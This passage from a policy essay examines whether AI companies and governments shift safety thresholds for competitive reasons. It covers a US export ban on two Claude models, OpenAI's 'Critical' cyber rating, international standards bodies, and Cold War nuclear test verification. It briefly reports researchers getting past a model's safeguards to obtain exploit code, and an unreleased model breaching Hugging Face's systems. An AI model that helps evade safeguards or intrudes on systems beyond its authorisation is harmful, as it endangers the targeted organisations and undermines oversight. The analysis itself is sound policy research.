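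The argument is more convincing for pauses than for ordinary safeguards. A company that stops training for a year could fall far behind, while one that filters dangerous biology questions loses some customers and computing power but can keep improving its models. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this difference, since the company has kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse unconditionally.

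Anthropic also changed the rule in advance. It writes that the scenario it feared "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Koessler and colleagues had warned against this kind of reasoning from expected competition.

### When the thresholds themselves moved

The clearest change to a capability threshold came as Anthropic's models approached it. The company's old policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short, but conceded that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, based on a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

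In July Anthropic narrowed the remaining threshold. It explained that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors kept the overall pace constant or slowing. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which it says has proved hard to define. That difficulty is a plausible technical reason for the change, and the company also promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its newer models. But a threshold that rises when a model gets close to it provides less protection than it seemed to, whether or not a competitor was involved.

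National rivalry explains these revisions poorly. If Anthropic had rewritten its policy to help the United States stay ahead of China, it would probably have strengthened its promises to protect its models from foreign spies. Instead, it moved RAND Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level attackers, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Commercial competition and the cost of that security fit the change better.

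Anthropic's definition of the research threshold includes a geopolitical criterion. It concerns fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI, where fast progress could threaten international security or disrupt "the global balance of power". Someone who cared only about reducing harm might include this criterion, because a sudden shift in power could start a war. The definition also covers shifts in America's favour, which would be surprising if the aim were simply to preserve an American advantage.

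Other revisions have had little to do with competitors. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI still covers harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote for regulators. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision added a lower set of thresholds and a stronger security level. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this an improvement overall, though the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

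### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, after a report about the safeguards on one of them, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States.

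The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The ban would also have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, the company the order affected. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

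Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities, although all three were less capable than Fable 5. All eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit. If these results are right, foreigners barred from using Fable 5 could still get this particular ability from other models.

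But Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion. Its comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers found, and Mythos 5 could do much more with its safeguards off. A government might reasonably have feared that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one, especially three days after release. Anthropic says nobody had found a way to unlock a wide range of harmful abilities in Fable 5.

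Anthropic's automated filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin around the dangerous ones. The company says the reported failure was minor because it fell inside this margin, which Anthropic had made unusually wide for Fable 5. A developer with narrower filters might have allowed the same work openly, and nobody would have called that a safeguard failure. If governments act whenever someone gets round a filter, without asking what ability the person gained, they will give companies a reason to filter less.

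Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. The fix therefore restored the restrictions on Fable 5, but it may have done little to limit what a determined user could obtain. Anthropic also reports that the government's own testers, researchers from CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's summary of their view.

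### The government's reasons

The administration said it acted on national security grounds. Bove reports that it feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and misuse the models. When the controls ended, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Testers can use jailbreaks to check whether attackers can misuse a model, but it is less clear how they would test its alignment with a country's interests.

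Nationality is a crude way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept using the model, while a French hospital's security team could not. Like the controls on chips and model weights, the order relied on export powers, which govern what foreigners may receive and can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Officials who wanted to act within days may have used these powers because they were available, even if they did not fit the danger very well.

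The controls ended in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. US organisations therefore got the more dangerous model back before foreigners got the less dangerous one. This order favoured Americans, but many of those organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so the early access also had a defensive purpose.

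Anthropic made several commitments when it announced the lifting:

- It will give government testers early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

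The company presents these as a continuation of earlier work and new proposals, and does not describe them as conditions the government imposed. But it made them just after the government showed that it could take the company's best models off the market.

There is some reason to suspect the order was punitive. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The order also applied only to Anthropic's models, although other companies' models could apparently do the same thing.

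The suspicion that the government was punishing a domestic company is reasonable, but the public evidence does not settle it. The government was responding to a specific report from Amazon, accepted a technical fix and ended the controls after 18 days. Officials also requested a voluntary withdrawal, as one might expect if they thought the danger was real. Even if the suspicion is correct, punishing a domestic company differs from seeking an advantage over another country. The order would have been an abuse of a safety power, but not a bent criterion in the sense used here.

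### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the restrictions, President Trump signed an order on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a clearinghouse for federal agencies to handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government, including the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the Office of the National Cyber Director, while officials developed the order's approach. The government used a different power against Anthropic when it imposed the restrictions.

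By September the White House had still not published the framework for its voluntary hacking tests of the most advanced American models, so it is hard to check how far the approach reaches. Anthropic's promise of early access covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. This criterion is relative to existing models, so a model that only matched a foreign rival's would not qualify, however dangerous it was, and the threshold would rise whenever any country released a more capable model.

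### A severity scale for safeguard failures

Companies and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Two of its four proposed criteria concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon a jailbreak could become a real problem.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding |
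|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | It works for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack | Only routine defensive work |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try | Not stated |
| Discoverability | It needs specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online | Not stated |

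The scale would have helped in June, because it separates getting round a filter from gaining a dangerous ability. But the companies have not published a rule for combining the scores, and the choice could decide the result. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3, and a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new (0), works for a few tasks (1), is very easy to use (3) and is all over the internet (3):

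Sum: 0 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 out of 12

Product: 0 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 0

If officials add the scores, they get a moderately serious failure. If they multiply them, they get a harmless one.

Competition also affects the first criterion, capability gain, which falls when someone releases a weaker but widely available model that can do the same thing. A new Chinese open-weight model could therefore immediately lower the severity of a jailbreak in an American model. This is fair only if attackers can get the Chinese model and use it for the same task.

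### Models rated "Critical"

OpenAI's recent experience gives some evidence of what happens when a model reaches a threshold while competitors are close behind. A model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

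On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that a model called Astra might have reached the threshold. Another of its unreleased models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models that the company intended to release. The company also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold and isolated its research systems more strictly. Some Astra training continued under the new controls. The extra monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, a substantial burden for a company competing with other developers.

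OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking before the release. OpenAI did not raise the threshold to avoid the rating, which counts against the idea that companies quietly move their thresholds. But the consequence was milder than the word "halt" suggested, and under the framework OpenAI's own leadership decides when the safeguards are good enough.

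Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". The company was clearly considering its competitors, but the reasons it gave for the new rules were the abilities and behaviour of its own models.

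UK AISI gave the rating some outside support on 1 December. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, it reported that both models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The testers had switched the safeguards off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute concluded that the result supported a "Critical" rating for both models.

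A few days later, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent people from using their models to develop new attacks.

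None of the three companies' published capability thresholds mentions cryptography, so the reported request did not follow from them. A cautious regulator might ask for a pause because a serious weakness in common encryption could expose banks, hospitals and private messages. The NSA also has a strategic interest, since it intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones and could exploit a weakness that only it knew about. It would be easier to distinguish these two aims if it were known whether the agency wants the flaws repaired quickly or kept secret for longer than repairs require. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause would preserve an American advantage only until someone elsewhere found the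 same weakness, and defenders would have lost time they could have spent fixing it.

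## Who writes the international standards, and who gains from them?

Engineers, consultants, academics and officials write AI standards in committees where countries hold the votes. Americans lead the main international committee, but the EU is writing its own versions of the standards that matter most for its AI Act. China works in the international committee and has also proposed a new world body for AI, headquartered in Shanghai.

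### How a draft becomes a standard

SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, works through national standards bodies such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The national bodies vote on whether to start a project. A working group of experts then writes a draft and revises it after the national bodies comment. According to Danish Standards' *How does a committee work?*, a country can only vote yes or no in the final vote, without technical comments. Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

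Denmark's vote counts as much as China's. But by the final vote, the experts who wrote the first draft have already settled most of the wording, and a country that objects can only help to block the standard.

ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, will chair the committee until the end of 2027, according to ISO. He has chaired it since it began. Someone from ANSI will chair the parent committee, JTC 1, from 2027 to 2029, according to resolutions published by ISO (2026).

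Countries share the other senior jobs more widely. The latest list of officers from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) had 13 convenors, who run the working groups. Britain and Japan had two each, and nine other countries, including the United States and China, had one each. An Irish convenor ran the group on trustworthiness. Both convenors of the testing group, which is developing a standard for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), were British. ISO tells chairs to set aside their national positions, and a chair can't outvote anyone, but the officers manage the agenda and judge when a group has reached consensus.

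### Europe's timetable

The European committee, JTC 21, also works through national bodies. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, says it has hundreds of experts. The committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in development, according to a Luxembourg government factsheet from Portail Qualité.

Only one of them gives companies a presumption that they comply with the AI Act. This is EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The dates below come from ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), Digital Policy Alert, DIN (2026) and the European Parliament. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, and DIN is Germany's standards body.)

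| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees on a draft of EN 18286 |
| 22 January 2026 | Public comment on EN 18286 closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes legal effect |
| 11 November 2026 | German public comment closes on the draft risk-management standard, EN 18228 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules start for high-risk uses such as hiring |
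| 2 August 2028 | The rules start for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

EN 18286 took legal effect a little under nine months after comments closed. At the same pace, the risk-management standard would take effect in early August 2027, giving companies about four months to adjust before the first high-risk rules apply. The other standards the Commission requested are still in development, so some may well arrive after the rules apply.

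To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures. They can publish a standard without a further formal vote if the vote at the public comment stage is positive. They also asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. Some of the committee's experts objected. The shortcuts favour those already taking part, and a country that planned to object in the formal vote may not get the chance.

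### Who is in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The European Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to a questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group. The Commission holds no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

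The questionnaire does not settle the dispute. An "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, so the campaigners want consultants to name their clients. A headcount also treats someone who attends twice a year the same as someone whose employer pays them to draft full-time. At a January seminar held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. ETUC can give its opinion on a draft, but only the national bodies can vote, and ETUC doesn't have enough experts to send one to each of the 34 countries' committees. The EU gives it about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not just AI.

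Small companies have some influence through their EU-funded association, Small Business Standards, which runs the working group responsible for both the quality and the risk-management standards.

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and warn of problems, but they don't vote or draft. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). For now the working papers are confidential, and the committee's code of conduct forbids experts to reveal who said what. An outsider who suspected that a company or government had shaped a European standard to suit itself would struggle to get the earlier drafts that could prove it.

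### How a voluntary document gains force

EN 18286 gained its force from EU law, whereas American standards are more often adopted because buyers expect them. Daniel Remler predicted in Just Security that cloud companies and large customers would be the first to adopt a NIST standard for model testing, to satisfy their own clients and auditors, and that federal buyers would follow.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their product rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. A country that gets its preferred method into an ISO standard can therefore use trade law to argue that others should accept it. The agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to a medical device containing AI than to an online chatbot.

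The European Commission has already ruled that one international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The standard, published in 2023, covers the management of AI within an organisation, and many companies had hoped that following it would be enough. The Commission cited "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO's definition, a company that sells unreliable hiring software could manage the risk to its profits well while rejected applicants bore the harm.

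Somebody who cared only about reducing harm could easily have made the same decision, so it is poor evidence of protectionism. JTC 21 also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). That phrase could refer to fundamental rights or industrial policy. But JTC 21 let the international committee lead on more technical subjects, such as activity logging in AI systems and measuring the robustness of neural networks.

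### Krasner's game

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner explained why countries that would all gain from a common standard may still fight over it. He looked at international disputes over broadcasting, radio frequencies and satellites, and thought that governments often knew they would gain from an agreement but disagreed about which one to make. Many other scholars at the time treated cooperation mainly as a matter of overcoming distrust.

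Suppose the United States prefers the ISO standard because its companies already follow it, while the EU prefers its own. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | EU uses the European standard | EU uses the ISO standard |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses the European standard** | US 3, EU 5 | US 1, EU 1 |
| **US uses the ISO standard** | US 1, EU 1 | US 5, EU 3 |

Both sides do better sharing either standard than using different ones. Once they have agreed on one, neither gains by abandoning it unilaterally, since its score would fall to 1. But switching to the other standard would take two points from one side and give them to the other.

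Now let p be the probability, in Washington's eyes, that the EU will stick to its own standard. Washington expects:

- from insisting on the ISO standard: 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p
- from accepting the European one: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Washington does better by insisting as long as p is below 2/3. Europe can lower that threshold by using its market. If American companies that ignore the European standard also lose European customers, so that the US score in that case falls from 1 to −1, insisting is worth only 5 − 6p. Washington should then give way once p passes 1/2.

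Krasner describes three uses of power, including changing the payoffs and deciding who may play. The Commission gave the AI work to CEN and CENELEC and left out ETSI, the third official European standards body, where companies, including foreign ones, are members in their own right. In 2022, after the Commission complained about the influence of foreign companies in ETSI, the EU had also passed a law under which only national standards bodies can make key decisions on the standards it requests. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of procedure had a strategic aim, though it doesn't show that any technical requirement changed as a result.

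The last is setting the rules, such as who moves first. A side that commits early leaves the other to choose between a payoff of 3 and a payoff of 1. Here ISO and IEC moved more than two years before Europe, but that didn't decide the matter, because the Commission could refuse to recognise ISO/IEC 42001.

The game also shows why sincere safety concerns are hard to tell from bargaining. Suppose the EU really believes that the ISO standard would leave its citizens unprotected, so that its score for sharing that standard is 0 instead of 3. The European standard is then its best choice whatever Washington does, and Washington, knowing this, should adopt it too. A government that only wanted to help its own companies would therefore have a reason to claim the same belief. To tell the two apart, one has to check whether the differences between the European and ISO standards protect anyone.

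### Why some countries' companies get their way

Krasner's account treats each country as a single actor with a certain amount of power. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that power and money are not enough to shape international standards. Companies also need to hear about a project early and have someone to present their shared position, and that depends on how their country organises its domestic standards work.

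European countries typically have one national body that gathers the views of industry and passes them to ISO and IEC. The United States has hundreds of competing private standards organisations, which ANSI only loosely coordinates. Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in several industries and found that American ones tended to learn of international product standards later and to have less influence on them than European ones. They found the reverse in accounting, where the United States had a single strong body, Europe's arrangements were fragmented, and American companies did better. This comparison is the best part of their case, because American power or weakness alone would have produced the same result in both fields.

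AI fits the theory only partly. Americans hold SC 42's chair and secretariat, which is more than one would expect from a country with a handicap. But holding these offices is not the same as influencing the text of a standard, which is what Büthe and Mattli measured. The largest AI companies can also afford to follow every committee themselves, so they may not need a national body to tell them what is happening, though a small American software company probably does.

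China organises its standards work centrally, so according to the theory its influence should be growing. Having one convenor out of 13 is weak evidence of that. Counting how many of each country's comments SC 42 accepted would be a better test, but those records are confidential.

### The American complaints

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI and said that the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. That July, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

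The complaint is strongest for those models, since American companies make most of the large ones sold in Europe. But the Commission has not requested harmonised standards for those models, so JTC 21 can't be the source of the burden. The standards it is writing apply to high-risk systems such as hiring software and medical devices, which many European companies also sell. In the same month as Meta's refusal, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years.

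A separate European standard puts some American companies at a disadvantage. If a management system for each standard cost €200,000, with no savings from doing both, an American company that needs ISO/IEC 42001 for its customers at home and EN 18286 for Europe would pay €400,000. A German company that sells only in Europe would pay €200,000, but one that also exports to America would pay €400,000 too. The cost depends on where a company sells, and it matters far less to Google than to a start-up.

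The EU notified its draft Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers in 2021, which let other governments comment. Governments can raise concerns and ask for explanations there, but the committee has no power to rule on them. Objecting is easy, so an objection is weak evidence that a rule is protectionist. A detailed objection can still be useful if it names a less restrictive rule that would protect people equally well.

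### Rival forums

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China's accompanying plan for global AI governance also supported standards work in existing bodies, including ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. Under the American plan, officials were to counter Chinese influence in several international organisations, partly because Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

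Krasner would see this as a dispute over who may take part and under what rules. A host country can shape a new organisation's staff, agenda and membership. Poorer countries might still have good reasons to join, such as training, cheap models and a say they lack elsewhere. Their support wouldn't show that they shared Beijing's view of what makes AI safe, which includes following its rules on political content.

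In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of a smaller group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs, but methods for measuring dangerous abilities are still useful to people who care about safety.

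Remler proposes building joint tests with allies on this network. He says its members are the United States and nine other governments, and that they already share evaluation methods. China is not a member, so a method the members agree on may not address an objection that a Chinese tester would raise.

### Where rivals might cooperate

In the early 1960s, at the height of the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing it benefited the United States because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses cases like this to examine which kinds of AI safety research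 rivals could share today.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work with a rival might make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let someone plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. Tests of whether AI can help with biological or nuclear weapons are difficult to collaborate on, because a good test may itself contain sensitive information. They conclude that shared protocols and ways of verifying what others are doing with AI may be particularly suitable for joint work.

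Governments have cooperated much less than researchers. American AI safety researchers have worked with researchers in China more than with those in any other foreign country since 2017, when China overtook Britain, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

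In Krasner's terms, the common standards on these subjects are worth nearly the same to both sides. If Washington and Beijing wanted a common way to report that a model had escaped its developer's control, each might score 5 under either country's version, and they would have little reason to fight over which one to use. A common test of political bias would be at the other extreme, since each government would fail the answers that the other requires.

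Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits for later research, so they can say where joint work would be least dangerous but not where it would help most. The usual worry about helping a rival does not apply to verification, because each side wants the other's checks to work. But verification would be the hardest area to agree on if either government planned to break the rules.

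## How earlier disputes over strategic technical criteria were settled

Governments have fought over technical criteria before, and some of those disputes are old enough that outsiders now know who was right. Critics suspected officials of manipulating a measurement of nuclear tests, an export limit on supercomputers and several encryption standards. The critics were right in some cases and wrong in others, and it often took more than a decade to find out.

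### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was a strategic choice. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits. The 150-kiloton limit did little to restrict the American weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage in very large tests, since those in Nevada damaged buildings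 in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site.

The later quarrel was about measurement. An underground explosion sends out P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Seismologists average the readings from many stations to get a magnitude, m, and convert it to a yield, Y, in kilotons. The US government kept its own formula classified, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published one for large explosions in Nevada:

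log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. With that magnitude, the formula gives:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, so Y ≈ 630 kilotons

That is four times the limit. But the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same explosion therefore has a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. Before using the Nevada formula, a seismologist has to subtract this difference, called the bias, b:

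log₁₀ Y = 1.25(m − b) − 4.95

Leaving out the correction for a bias of b multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(1.25b). From 1977 the US government used a bias of 0.2. Evernden and Marsh thought the right value for Kazakhstan was 0.45, and other estimates were around 0.35. The table shows how a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have looked in each case.

| True bias | Estimate with no correction | Estimate with the official correction of 0.2 |
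|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 410 kilotons | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 550 kilotons | 310 kilotons |

A perfectly legal test could therefore look like a serious violation even after the official correction.

American officials had good reason to know this. In 1965 the United States had set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. By the formula above, that error implies a bias of about 0.46. Studies inside the Defense Department had also shown the bias between the American and Soviet sites by the early 1970s.

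Van der Vink and Paine report that in 1977 a scientific panel advising the Air Force accepted the need for a correction but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh write that the government never gave its reasons. Such caution is defensible if missing a violation is worse than raising a false alarm, but not when officials treat the cautious estimate as their best one and accuse the other side of cheating.

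The government adopted the small correction under President Carter, who wanted to ban nuclear tests altogether, so hostility to a test ban is a poor explanation for the figure. Such hostility explains more of what happened later, when the Reagan administration opposed further limits on testing and reported "likely" Soviet violations throughout the 1980s, long after seismologists had explained the error.

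### How seismologists settled it

The best evidence came from measurements that did not need the disputed correction. Explosions also produce Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh calculated yields for 33 Soviet tests from both P-waves and Rayleigh waves. Without correction, the P-wave estimates were three to four times as high as the Rayleigh-wave estimates. Correcting for a bias of 0.45 made the two sets of estimates agree for Kazakhstan, and a bias of 0.35 did the same for the Arctic site.

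Another check was to measure American tests in the same way. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests appeared to exceed it. This would be expected if both countries were testing up to the limit, because random error puts the estimates for about half of all 150-kiloton tests slightly too high.

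The office concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

A few small violations remain possible. Even with a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated a mean of about 175 kilotons for the five largest recent tests in Kazakhstan. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced another team's calculation, based on both kinds of wave, that the six largest averaged 150 kilotons. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. The evidence against large-scale cheating is therefore stronger than the evidence that every test was legal.

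Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes a technical conference in the late 1950s at which American and Soviet scientists split along national lines over instruments, theories and the handling of data. By the 1980s, experts were more independent of their governments. Many of the people who rejected the American accusation were American, including staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons and had little obvious reason to defend Moscow.

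Seismologists also improved the method. With P waves alone, the usual uncertainty was a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining n independent methods, each with that uncertainty, reduces the factor to:

F = 2^(1/√n)

Averaging three methods gives an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5. But averaging reduces only random error, so it would not have corrected the Nevada bias. Seismologists needed Soviet explosions of known yield to do that. The office estimated that calibrating with these explosions would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3.

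The Reagan administration preferred to measure tests on site, with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. In a joint experiment in 1988, this method put an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Soviet seismologists measured it at 140. The State Department declared that the test complied with the treaty, which shows that American officials were willing to allow for measurement error when the test was their own.

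In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded a third kind of wave from four of the more recent explosions, and the yields estimated from those waves all agreed with the published ones to within a factor of 1.3. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped its claim of a "likely" violation and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty that September, about 14 years after the first mistaken estimates.

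Van der Vink and Paine's article favours a complete test ban, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had helped set up seismic stations near the Soviet site, so they were not neutral. But the physical evidence doesn't depend on their account of anyone's motives.

### Supercomputers between two limits

The American export limits on fast computers in the 1990s were strategic from the start, as today's chip limits are. Officials rated each computer in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Under the policy President Clinton announced in October 1995, exporters selling to countries such as Russia and China needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military, or above 7,000 if the buyer was civilian.

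The numbers drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, who looked for a range in which a limit could work. The lower end was the performance of computers that governments could no longer control, because companies sold so many or because buyers could easily upgrade smaller machines, so a limit below it would be useless. The upper end was the performance that important military work needed, and a limit above it would let that work go ahead.

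A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, spelled out the premises behind such a limit:

- some important military problems are impossible, or possible only in a badly degraded form, without these computers
- countries of concern have the scientists and the military resources to work on those problems
- the computers have features that make effective control possible.

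If any premise fails, the case for a limit fails too. The range can also close over time. Suppose the uncontrollable level starts at 7,000 MTOPS and doubles every two years, and a certain weapons simulation needs 20,000. After three years:

7,000 × 2^(3/2) ≈ 19,800

Soon afterwards, no limit can both be enforceable and stop the simulation.

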